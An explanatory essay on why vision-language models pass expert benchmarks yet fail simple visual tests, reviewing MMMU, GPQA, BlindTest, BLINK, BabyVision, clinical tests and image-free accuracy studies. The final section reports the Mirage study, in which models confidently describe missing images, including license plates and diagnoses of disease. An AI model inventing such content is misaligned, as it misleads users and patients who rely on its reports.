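# Why vision-language models pass expert benchmarks and fail simple visual tasks

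## What expert benchmarks and simple perceptual tests measure

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, which research papers also call multimodal large language models. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. An expert benchmark contains questions that need specialist knowledge or long reasoning, such as a university exam question about a graph or a medical scan. A simple perceptual test contains questions that ordinary people can answer quickly from the image alone, such as how many objects there are, where a line leads, or which object is in front of another. The best models now score about as well as human experts on image questions from university courses, but still get some of the simple questions wrong.

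One history question in MMMU-Pro, a harder revision of the expert benchmark MMMU, shows an image and offers four possible explanations for the trend in it: migration into Central Asia, disease spreading along the Silk Road, Mongol invasions, or famine after crop failures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the top model on Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* leaderboard in September 2026, answered 90.64% of about 1,700 MMMU-Pro questions correctly. A simpler question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that multiple models from different companies get this question wrong, but does not name the models.

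Researchers explain such failures in three ways. The models may lack basic visual skills. Expert benchmarks may overstate the models' visual ability, since a model can sometimes answer from general knowledge and the wording of the question. Or the models may have the skills but apply them unreliably. Knowing how a model turns pixels into words and what a benchmark score measures helps in judging between these explanations.

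### How a model takes in an image

The language model at the core of the system represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The system must convert an image into a sequence of such vectors before the language model can process it.

In the most common design, the software first resizes the picture to dimensions that the model accepts, such as 336 by 336 pixels, a common size in open models of 2023. At that size, a square photo 3,360 pixels wide shrinks to a tenth of its width, and a wisp of steam 30 pixels across shrinks to 3. Later steps cannot recover detail lost here. Newer systems often accept larger pictures, or divide a large picture into tiles and process each one, which loses less detail.

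Next the software cuts the resized picture into a grid of small squares called patches. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, 24 fit along each side, so the picture becomes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The grid's position doesn't depend on what the picture contains, so one mug may spread over a dozen patches, and a single patch may hold the edges of two mugs.

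The vision encoder, a neural network usually pretrained on very large collections of images, then turns the patches into vectors. Each patch's vector takes in information from the other patches, so the output for a patch on a mug's rim also reflects what surrounds it.

A projection converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. In the simplest case, this is one matrix multiplication. If the encoder produces vectors *v* of 1,024 numbers and the language model uses 4,096 numbers per word, training finds a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, and the language model receives *Wv*. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) describes several variants among the models it tested. MiniGPT-4 has a linear projection like this one. BLIP-2 places a set of learned "query" vectors between the encoder and the language model to collect information from the encoder's output.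 Fuyu projects the patches straight into the language model's word space.

Finally, the language model processes the image vectors together with the question and writes its answer piece by piece. Many current models write out some reasoning first. The model usually picks each piece with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question about the same picture.

This sequence has no counting routine, so the language model has to work out the number of mugs from the encoder's vectors, using whatever it has learned to do with them. A wrong count could start at any stage, and outsiders have a hard time identifying which one because companies publish little about the inner design of their leading models.

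### What a score counts

Most benchmark scores are pass@1 scores, which measure the chance that a single try is correct. If a model gets six tries at each of three questions and succeeds six times on the first, three times on the second and never on the third, its pass@1 is 1, 0.5 and 0 on those questions, and its score is the average, 50%. Kelly and colleagues calculate pass@1 this way, from six tries per question. Vals AI gave each model one try per question, which estimates the same quantity with more noise. Vals AI puts the standard deviation of its scores at about one percentage point, so the gap between first place (90.64%) and second (89.88%) is little evidence that the first model is better. An average also doesn't show whether a model fails the same questions every time or different ones on each try. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct, and pass^k, the chance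 that all of them are, help distinguish these cases.

The chance level is the score expected from blind guessing. On 100 questions with four options each, that is about 25 correct answers. A model that can solve 60 of the questions and guesses blindly on the other 40 gets about 60 + 10 = 70. Given a score *s* and a chance level *c*, the share of questions the model can solve is therefore roughly (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), here (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. This correction is rough because a model that can rule out one or two options does better than blind guessing. Questions without options have a much lower chance level, though not quite zero, since always answering "four" to counting questions will sometimes be right.

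A human baseline is the score that people get on the same questions, so it depends on who is tested and under what conditions. Suppose three students answer the same 30 questions and get 23, 25 and 27 right, or 77%, 83% and 90%. A model that gets 26 right (87%) beats the middle student but not the best one. Whether it has reached "human level" depends on which student the benchmark uses as its baseline, and much confusion about AI scores comes from not specifying this.

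### MMMU

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) traces the history of image benchmarks from the ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010 and required a program to choose the right label for a photo from 1,000 options. As models neared the top score on one benchmark after another, researchers moved on to questions that required reasoning, and then to expert exams.

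MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) belongs to this last group. It has 11,550 questions in 30 university subjects across art and design, business, science, medicine, the humanities and social sciences, and engineering. Yue and colleagues recruited more than 50 university students, who collected questions from textbooks and online sources and wrote some of their own. The images include charts, maps, sheet music, chemical structures, paintings and medical pictures. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short answer. The team sorted the questions by difficulty and removed about a tenth of them as very easy, so any questions that could be answered just by looking at the image were unlikely to remain.

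An expert benchmark question usually requires identifying what is in the picture, interpreting it with knowledge of the field, and reasoning from there to the answer. One computer science question shows a diagram of an automaton, a simple abstract machine, with some states drawn as double circles. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model, identified the double circles but got the answer wrong because it did not interpret them as the states in which the machine accepts its input.

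Yue and colleagues had experts analyze 150 of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU. The experts attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge, 26% to faulty reasoning, and the rest to other causes such as misread questions. A model could therefore gain many points on MMMU by learning more chemistry and economics, without seeing any better.

To set a human baseline, 90 final-year college students, three per subject, answered the 900 questions in MMMU's validation set, which researchers use for tuning. They could consult their textbooks but not the internet. The paper calls these students "experts" and reports scores of 76.2% for the worst, 82.6% for the middle and 88.6% for the best. Random guessing scores 22.1% on these questions and 23.9% on the 10,500 questions of the main test set. GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the test set, or about 42% after the correction for guessing described above. Leading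 open models such as LLaVA-1.5 scored about 34% before correction, roughly ten points better than guessing.

Scores have since risen into the human range, though how far is less certain than some papers suggest. In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, which would put it above the best student, but they give no source. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the February 2026 launch post for a rival model, listed Gemini 3 Pro at 87.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 86.7% and Alibaba's own Qwen3.5 at 85.0%. The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* reported that Google claimed 81% on MMMU-Pro at launch. The 87.2% figure is better supported, and it places Gemini 3 Pro between the middle student and the best.

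Newer models mostly have scores on MMMU-Pro rather than the original MMMU, if on either. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra include neither. In Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, an independent ranking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lead with 89%. Vals AI no longer runs MMMU-Pro on new models because scores have saturated, so the test barely distinguishes the leading ones. It also says the leading models have slightly surpassed the best human experts, but this compares the models' scores on the revised questions with the 88.6% scored by students who answered only the original MMMU. The leading models probably score about as well as the best students, but showing that they are better than experts would require a human baseline on MMMU-Pro itself.

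### GPQA

Discussions of expert-level AI often cite GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) alongside MMMU. David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that a web search would not give the answer away. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the right field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognised their own mistakes. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, nine points above chance, despite having free use of the web and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average.

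Most reports now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark was released. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 96.0% for that model, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives an independent measurement of 96.3%, which means about eight wrong answers. GPQA Diamond is not one of the nine components of the composite index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

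Artificial Analysis prints the 65% expert and 34% non-expert scores next to its Diamond scores, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives them for the full set of 448 questions. Rein's team kept a question for Diamond only if both of its expert annotators had answered it correctly and most non-experts had not. This rule guarantees those annotators a score of 100% on Diamond, and the 65% doesn't measure expert performance there.

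GPQA has no images, so a high score shows knowledge and reasoning but gives no evidence about vision. It is therefore not puzzling that a model can score 96% on GPQA Diamond and miscount mugs. Such mistakes are puzzling when a model does well on MMMU, where the images are supposed to matter.

### Simple perceptual tests

Simple perceptual tests are designed so that answering a question requires only seeing what is in the image. Two recent examples show the range of approaches.

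To build BabyVision, Chen and colleagues chose about 100 images from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar ones. They discarded pictures that contained much text or required cultural knowledge, and two experts independently checked that each answer was unambiguous and followed largely from the image. The benchmark has 388 questions of 22 types, such as following one line through a tangle, finding the odd one out, or matching an object to its shadow. About two thirds have no answer options. If the others had four options each, guessing would score about 9%.

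On BabyVision, a set of children's picture puzzles, adults scored 94.1% and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the paper, scored 49.7%. The same model scores 87.2% on MMMU in Alibaba Cloud's table. GPT-5.2 is half a point behind Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU but about 15 points behind on BabyVision, with 34.4%, so the MMMU scores hardly reflect the difference between these two models on the puzzles.

Kelly and colleagues at Google started from blunders that people had posted on social media after new models came out. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or plain perception, and startling for a leading model to get wrong. They kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, so the scores measure performance on known weak spots rather than in everyday use. Of the final 544 questions, 316 come with an image and 228 are text only, so the set tests elementary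 skills in general, with simple perception as its largest part.

Filtering the questions raised their human baseline. Four people, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, each attempted all 315 candidate questions, and 80.3% of their individual answers were correct. The team then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that were ambiguous or otherwise faulty. Accuracy on the remaining 136 was 90.8%, and people typically needed about a minute for each visual question. The benchmark's other 408 questions are close variants of these 136 and have no human baseline.

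By November 2026 the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try, a higher score than one person working alone got on the 136. Current models therefore answer most simple questions correctly, even ones that researchers chose because they were hard for earlier models. Across all 18 models tested, about 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often a misjudged position, direction or path, or a miscount.

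## The view that models lack basic visual skills

Some researchers think that vision-language models lack visual abilities that people use without noticing, such as telling whether two shapes touch, following one line past another, or counting overlapping objects. On this view, models do well on expert benchmarks because knowledge and reasoning make up for weak visual skills, and they fail on simple pictures because knowledge doesn't help there. Since 2024, several groups have written tests of these abilities, and the models of the time did badly on nearly all of them. It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it fails such a test.

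### Shapes that touch or overlap

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, based their test, BlindTest, on the optometrist's eye chart. They did not use real charts because copies are on the internet and OpenAI's GPT-4o already read them very well. Charts show separate symbols with space around them, but the team expected models to perform poorly when shapes come close together, overlap or cross, so they designed BlindTest's seven tasks around those cases.

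Programs draw all the pictures. To test whether models can tell if two circles touch, a program draws two equal circles on a blank square canvas. It uses three canvas sizes, four diameters, four directions for lining up the pair, and 16 distances, from overlapping by a quarter of a diameter to standing half a diameter apart. That makes 3 × 4 × 16 × 4 = 768 pictures, and the positions of the circles determine the right answer. In the line task, the program draws a red and a blue line, each with one bend, so that they cross zero, one or two times. The team asked the models every question in two wordings.

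They tested four models that were among the best in mid-2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. It lists circles and pentagons separately, although they belong to one task.

| Task | Chance | Mean of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33 | 57 | 75 |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50 | 87 | 91 |
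| Name the circled letter in a word | 6 | 79 | 88 |
| Count 5 to 9 overlapping circles | 20 | 39 | 66 |
| Count 5 to 9 overlapping pentagons | 20 | 31 | 78 |
| Count 2 to 5 nested squares | 25 | 75 | 92 |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5 | 47 | 74 |
| Count the single-color paths between two stations on a simple subway map | 33 | 49 | 58 |
| Average | 24 | 58.07 | 77.84 |

Corrected for guessing, the average score corresponds to solving about 45% of the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to about 71%. The paper compares these scores with 100% accuracy for people, which the team expects but did not measure. The four models are also several generations behind the current ones.

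In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues compared the models' sight to that of a short-sighted person who sees fine details as blurry, or at worst to an intelligent blind person making educated guesses. They had some evidence for blur. When the gap between two circles was 5% of their diameter, GPT-4o correctly answered that they were not touching 18% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When the gap was half a diameter, it was right 96% of the time. In the letter task, all four models could spell out "Subdermatoglyphic" with a red oval drawn over it, but when they misidentified the circled letter, they often named one next to it.

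Other results fit the comparison with a short-sighted person less well. Such a person sees large print better than small print, yet most of the models did about equally well on small and large images, and on thin and thick lines. With the circles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "no" and missed a third of the slight overlaps, the opposite of GPT-4o's mistake. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) objected to the paper's title and framing as soon as it appeared. The published version keeps the title but leaves the comparison out of its abstract.

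The counting task shows more clearly what was going wrong. In one example, models were asked "How many circles are in the image?" about a picture of six overlapping circles in two rows, like the Olympic logo with an extra ring. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered six, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet answered five. Over the whole set, every model was at least 83% accurate when there were five circles, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% at five circles to 0% at six. When Gemini miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. With five pentagons instead of circles, it was right less than half the time.

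Gemini 1.5 Pro probably got its perfect score on five circles without counting them. It had seen the Olympic logo many times, and an image resembling the logo was enough to prompt the answer "five". People who think models lack basic visual skills suspect that the same thing happens on expert benchmarks, where the images are richer and the shortcuts harder to spot. They can also point out that GPT-4o did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks, including MMMU, but scored 50.23% on BlindTest against Gemini's 58.48%.

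### Tasks that resist words

*BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a test that relies much more on photographs. It turns 14 classic computer vision problems into 3,807 multiple-choice questions. Some ask which of two marked points in a photo is closer to the camera. Others mark a point in one photo and ask which of four marked points in a second photo, taken from a different angle or in different light, is the same spot. Others ask which of two surfaces is darker, which piece fits a missing part of a picture, or which of four pictures is a real photograph.

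Most of the questions take a person a few seconds, and people answered 95.70% correctly. Blind guessing would give 38.09%. GPT-4V scored 51.26%, Google's Gemini Pro 45.72% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 44.11%. GPT-4o did best, with 59.03%. After a correction for guessing, these scores imply that GPT-4V could solve about a fifth of the questions and GPT-4o about a third. The scores date from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models, but the explanation that came with them is still in use.

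Fu and colleagues think the tasks are hard for models because they "resist mediation through natural language". For example, it is much easier to describe a dog on a sofa than to describe a point on the dog's back precisely enough for someone else to find it in a second photo. To test this, they had GPT-4V write a detailed description of each image without knowing the question, then gave the description and the question to a version of GPT-4 that received no image. On MMBench, a general benchmark of image questions, this "blind" model scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-4V did with the images. On MMMU it scored 47.2%, 9.6 points lower than GPT-4V. On BLINK it did no better than guessing.

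The experiment is good evidence that a text description of the image is enough to answer many questions on the older benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that descriptions can't be enough for BLINK, because GPT-4V wrote them and did poorly on BLINK itself. A person who knew the question could write "point A is on the near cup, point B is on the wall behind it", and a model given only that text could easily answer. Some of BLINK's tasks, such as matching a spot across two photos, probably are hard to put into words. On others, the description may have failed because GPT-4V missed the relevant detail or had no reason to mention it.

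Fu and colleagues also tested neural networks trained for a single task. DepthAnything scored 97.58% at judging which point is closer, compared with 99.59% for people and 59.68% for GPT-4V. Another network scored 96.51% at matching spots across photos, compared with 33.72% for GPT-4V. The photos therefore contained the information, and neural networks could extract it. The general models either had not learned to extract it or could not use what they extracted.

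### Comparisons with patients and children

A low score on a new test is hard to interpret without knowing how much healthy people's scores vary. Doctors who examine stroke patients have tests for which this variation is known. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, gave 51 visual tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024. Of these, 29 came from sets that clinicians and researchers use to examine patients, and 22 came from a collection based on experimental psychology. Published norms for healthy adults existed for 24 tests, and the researchers recruited 60 people online to get norms for the rest.

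Clinicians usually count a result as a deficit if it is more than two standard deviations below the average of healthy adults. If healthy adults average 90% with a standard deviation of 4 points, any score below 82% is a deficit. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests for which the calculation was possible, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had deficits on 16. The tests they failed included comparing the lengths of lines and matching abstract blobs. The models did as well as people or better at recognizing objects, even those shown only as outlines or silhouettes. Their strengths and weaknesses were very similar, which suggests a common cause in how companies build such models. Some of the results are rough because one of the test sets has only five questions per test.

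A person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes that can follow damage to the visual cortex, according to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026). Patients with this condition usually have trouble recognizing objects too. Doctors have described a few who could recognize everyday objects but not simple geometric shapes, a pattern Storrs calls incredibly rare. People who can recognize an object can normally also see its parts. The models' results show that a system can recognize objects well and be much worse at seeing their parts, so good object recognition is poor evidence of good sight in general.

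BabyVision, the set of children's picture puzzles, uses children rather than patients as the point of comparison. Chen and colleagues grouped its 22 types of question into four categories: telling similar things apart, following lines and paths, understanding three-dimensional arrangements, and recognizing visual patterns. They found about 4,000 candidate images online, and annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each usable one. When the two expert reviewers disagreed about a question, the annotator revised it, and the team discarded it if the reviewers still disagreed.

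The adult score of 94.1% is the average of sixteen people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who answered the full set. Eleven models from 2025 answered every question three times, at the highest reasoning effort if they had such a setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4% and ByteDance's Doubao-1.8 at 30.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%, not far above the roughly 9% expected from guessing. The best model with openly available weights, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, got 22.2%. The table shows some of the question types where models did worst and two where Gemini 3 Pro did fairly well.

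| Question type | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks in a 3D stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Find identical figures | 80 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Solve a maze | 95 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Trace lines through intersections | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0.0 |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 19.1 |

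The types average about 18 questions each, so a difference of five or ten points within a row means little. In most rows, the gap between the adults and the models is much larger.

One of the line puzzles shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to one of three colored trash bins. The question is which bin each item goes into. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow and the apple core's to the green. Gemini 3 Pro got the newspaper right but swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

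The model's written reasoning describes a route for the cup that goes left from the starting dot, down the outside of the tangle, along the bottom and up to the green bin. It describes another route for the apple core, ending at the blue bin. It then assigns the newspaper to the one remaining bin, so its single correct answer came from elimination, not from following a line. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model jumped from one line to another where they crossed. A person can make the same mistake, but will usually notice it when tracing the line again with a finger.

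The team gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school population, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Each group had one 45-minute class period. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate scores read from the paper's chart: 40% for the three-year-olds, 65% for the six-year-olds and 88% for the twelve-year-olds, compared with about 45% for Gemini 3 Pro, 20% for GPT-5.2 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.5. Each question was worth five percentage points, so Gemini 3 Pro was about one question ahead of the average three-year-old and four behind the average six-year-old.

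*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also supports this view. It has 500 multiple-choice questions on ten tasks, such as reading a clock and finding a hidden figure. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.32 points out of 100, while GPT-5, the best of 20 models, scored 67.33. GPT-5 scored lowest, 48.00, on visual tracking, the ability to follow a path or trajectory. Only three children took the test, so their average is a weak baseline, but the 28-point gap is too large for the small sample to explain much of it.

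### From failed tests to missing abilities

Chen and colleagues conclude that current models lack "foundational visual competencies" that people develop before or alongside language. The argument is that infants a few months old can tell shapes apart and follow a moving object, and later abilities such as reading a map build on these skills. The models developed in the opposite order. They learned from enormous amounts of text and captioned pictures, so they picked up what people say about images without the visual skills people use to look at them. If this is right, an expert benchmark can't reveal the gap, because it tests later abilities and assumes the basic ones.

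The paper attributes this to a verbalization bottleneck, in which a model turns an image into something like language before reasoning about it and loses whatever language can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. This is close to the explanation in BLINK, and it fits the pattern of scores. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both did comparatively well on logical patterns, where a rule such as "the brown part moves two steps each time" can be put into words. Taken literally, though, the description is wrong for the usual design, in which the language model receives vectors from the vision encoder, not a written description. Those vectors could in principle hold the exact curve of an edge. Test scores alone can't show whether they do, or whether the language model can use them.

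BabyVision also overstates what young children can do. Its abstract says that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly, but those in the study got about eight of the 20 questions right. Scores more than doubled between the ages of three and twelve, so much of what BabyVision measures develops while children are doing puzzles, learning to count and going to school. The three-year-olds could also already talk. BabyVision is therefore a poor measure of abilities that develop before language, but a reasonable measure of abilities that almost every adult has.

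"Lack" may also be the wrong word. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.3% on one type of line-tracing question and 13.2% on another. A model that could not follow lines at all should fail both. It seems more likely that the model could follow lines under some conditions, but not through tangles with many crossings.

Ghosh, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Percept-V Challenge*, found a similar pattern with 6,000 computer-drawn pictures of simple shapes in 30 tasks. The best model, GPT-5-mini, averaged 55.22%. It scored 100% on two tasks about locating circles and 68% on one about counting them. Across the models, accuracy fell quickly as the number of objects grew. A missing ability would explain this drop, but so would a small error rate per object. A model that handles each object correctly 97% of the time will get all of 20 objects right only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

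As models have stopped failing the easiest tests, the claim about what they lack has become narrower than in BlindTest. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) argues that current models see individual details well enough but are bad at looking from place to place and keeping track of what they have found. It reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 fail tests that require combining evidence from distant parts of an image, even though some flagship models do well on earlier tests of simple shapes. The tests involve comparing two images, jumping from one clue to the next, and following a continuous contour. On two variants that are trivial for people, the models barely beat chance.

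### Pictures unlike the training data

One objection is that models may fail on circles and lines against a white background only because such pictures are unfamiliar. Their training pictures are mostly photographs, documents and drawings from the web, with captions that name what is in them. Storrs gives a version of this explanation herself, saying that web data contain plenty of named objects but fewer captions that state the size, shape and position of the lines in an image. According to the clinical study, its abstract shapes are probably rare in training data, and its tasks require the models to generalize to something new.

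Proponents of this view first reply that the test pictures are unfamiliar on purpose. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues drew them from scratch so that no model could have seen the questions before or guessed the answers from general knowledge. When a picture shows five circles, a model that knows the Olympic logo can appear to count them. Scores on tests with familiar pictures reflect both sight and memory, and nobody can tell from the score how much each contributed.

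I think comparisons that keep the style of the picture the same give a better answer. In the clinical study, models matched people at naming simple letters and shapes but did considerably worse when the same letters and shapes overlapped. In BlindTest, models counted circles accurately when the circles were far apart but failed when they overlapped. All these pictures are equally bare, so if bareness were the problem, the models should have failed the easy versions too.

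One result from BlindTest supports the objection, however. On average, the models counted the rows and columns of empty grids correctly only 34% of the time. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues put a single word in every cell, average accuracy nearly doubled, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 59.84% to 88.68%. The added words should make the grid harder to see, but tables in real documents nearly always have something in their cells, and the researchers suggest that the models were not used to empty ones. Unfamiliarity probably accounts for some of the failures on BlindTest, and for a large share of those on the grid task.

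Unfamiliar images account for less of the failure on the other tests. Many of BLINK's pictures are ordinary photographs, and BabyVision's come from the internet, where puzzles for children are common. But many of BLINK's questions depend on small circles that the team added to the photos. When Fu and colleagues examined 140 of GPT-4V's errors, they found that in 20% of them the model had misjudged where a circle was. These errors may show a weakness in locating marks, which is a visual skill, but they may also occur because photos with red circles on them are less common than plain photos.

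Tangtartharakul and Storrs answer the objection by pointing out that people taking these clinical tests for the first time have not practiced them either, yet find them trivial. Human sight develops for getting around in the world, which gives people a general ability to judge new shapes and arrangements immediately. A model that can compare the lengths of two lines only after training on pictures of lines has learned that task but still lacks the general ability. On this reading, the lack of training explains why models have the deficit and is not evidence against it.

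That answer is convincing about what the models of 2024 could do, but it changes the view. Developers can fill a gap in the training data, and Tangtartharakul and Storrs say they don't consider the deficits insurmountable. They suggest specialized training data, a different vision encoder, or letting a model write code that measures the lines. They doubt that incremental updates to models trained on captioned web images would be enough.

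## The view that expert benchmarks overstate visual understanding

Other researchers think expert benchmarks overstate how well models understand images, because a system trained on much of the internet can answer many questions about a picture without seeing it. If so, a high MMMU score is mainly evidence of knowledge, and it is less surprising that the same model miscounts mugs. To check this, researchers give a model the benchmark's questions without the images. The share it still gets right is its image-free accuracy.

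By 2017, researchers had noticed that programs could answer many questions about images from the wording of the question alone, and they rebuilt their datasets to expose this guessing (*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, 2026). Current models have far more knowledge to draw on when they guess.

### Answers without images on MMMU

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested 22 text-only language models on the questions from six image benchmarks. Google's Gemini Pro answered 42.9% of MMMU's validation questions correctly from the text alone, where random guessing gets 22.1%. Gemini Pro Vision, the version that takes images, got 44.4% with them, only 1.5 points more. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 53.6% with the images and 45.1% without them. On MMBench, a more general benchmark, GPT-4V fell from 69.6% to 17.6% without the images, so it relied on them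 much less for MMMU's expert questions.

The team gives two causes. The first is that some questions can be answered without the image. "What is the capital of Nebraska?" comes with a picture that anyone who knows the answer can ignore, and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" contains its own answer. The second is leakage, meaning that benchmark questions end up in the models' training data. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while the language model inside it had scored only 25.7% before its training on pictures. The team suspects that this training included some of the test questions. But the same language model scored 35.1% when the prompt included two example questions with answers, which helped it reply in the expected format, so format accounts for about half of the apparent leakage.

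The team then built a benchmark, MMStar, from questions that can't be answered without their images. They gave 22,401 existing questions to eight text-only models and dropped every question that more than two of the models answered correctly. Human reviewers then chose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607. On MMStar, the best text-only model scored 26.4%, close to the 24.6% expected from guessing. The filter guaranteed low scores for the eight models used in it, but the 14 other text-only models did no better. GPT-4V scored 57.1% with the images, 43.6 points more than without them. On MMMU, the images had added only 8.5 points to its score.

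### What MMMU-Pro changed

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), by the team behind MMMU, reports the same weakness in that benchmark. One question is about a cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, an American farmers' organization, and asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, picked "Western farmers" because it knew what the Grange was. Another question asks for the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, as labeled in a figure. Only one option lists the stages in their biological order, so a model that knows the order doesn't need the figure.

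MMMU-Pro differs from MMMU in three ways. First, Yue and colleagues had four text-only models answer each question ten times without the image, and removed the question if at least three of the models were right more than five times. They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 per subject. Second, they raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the result twice, discarding 70 questions. Third, annotators photographed or took screenshots of each question on a display, so that the text became part of the picture. A model's official score is the average of its results on the ten-option version and the picture version.

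The table shows GPT-4o's scores at each step. The last column applies the usual correction for guessing.

| Version | Random guessing (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, validation set | 22.1 | 69.1 | 60 |
| MMMU-Pro questions, four options | 24.9 | 64.7 | 53 |
| MMMU-Pro questions, ten options | 12.8 | 54.0 | 47 |
| MMMU-Pro questions inside the image | 12.4 | 49.7 | 43 |

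GPT-4o's official score fell about 17 points from MMMU to MMMU-Pro, which Yue and colleagues take as a sign that MMMU-Pro blocks shortcuts. But removing the questions that text-only models could answer lowered the score by only 4.4 points. Most of the drop came later, from the extra answer options and the photographed text, and fewer lucky guesses would by themselves explain about half of the loss from the extra options. GPT-4o's MMMU score evidently didn't depend mainly on questions that text-only models could answer.

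The filter may have missed many others, because it used openly available models from 2024. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice validation questions correctly without images. To test whether this came from knowledge or from patterns in the test, such as a type of answer that is usually right, they trained a small text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every question. Such training should raise the score if the test has patterns. It raised scores by 13.1 and 17.9 points on two benchmarks of spatial questions generated from templates but barely changed the score on MMMU, which suggests that the correct answers there came from knowledge. In a separate comparison, putting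 a larger language model inside the same vision-language system raised its MMMU score more than giving it the images did.

### The Mirage study

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the image-free check on leading models of late 2025 and also examined the models' written answers. The study first sent the models 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" with no image attached. In more than 60% of cases on average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt instead of saying that there was no image. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and counted 98 people in a missing crowd photo. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

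Asadi and colleagues call such an invented image a mirage. Most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time when given an added instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as is common in benchmark tests. The models detected the missing image more often in the companies' chat products. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of missing medical image, 200 times each, it reported disease, including heart attacks and skin cancers, far more often than normal findings.

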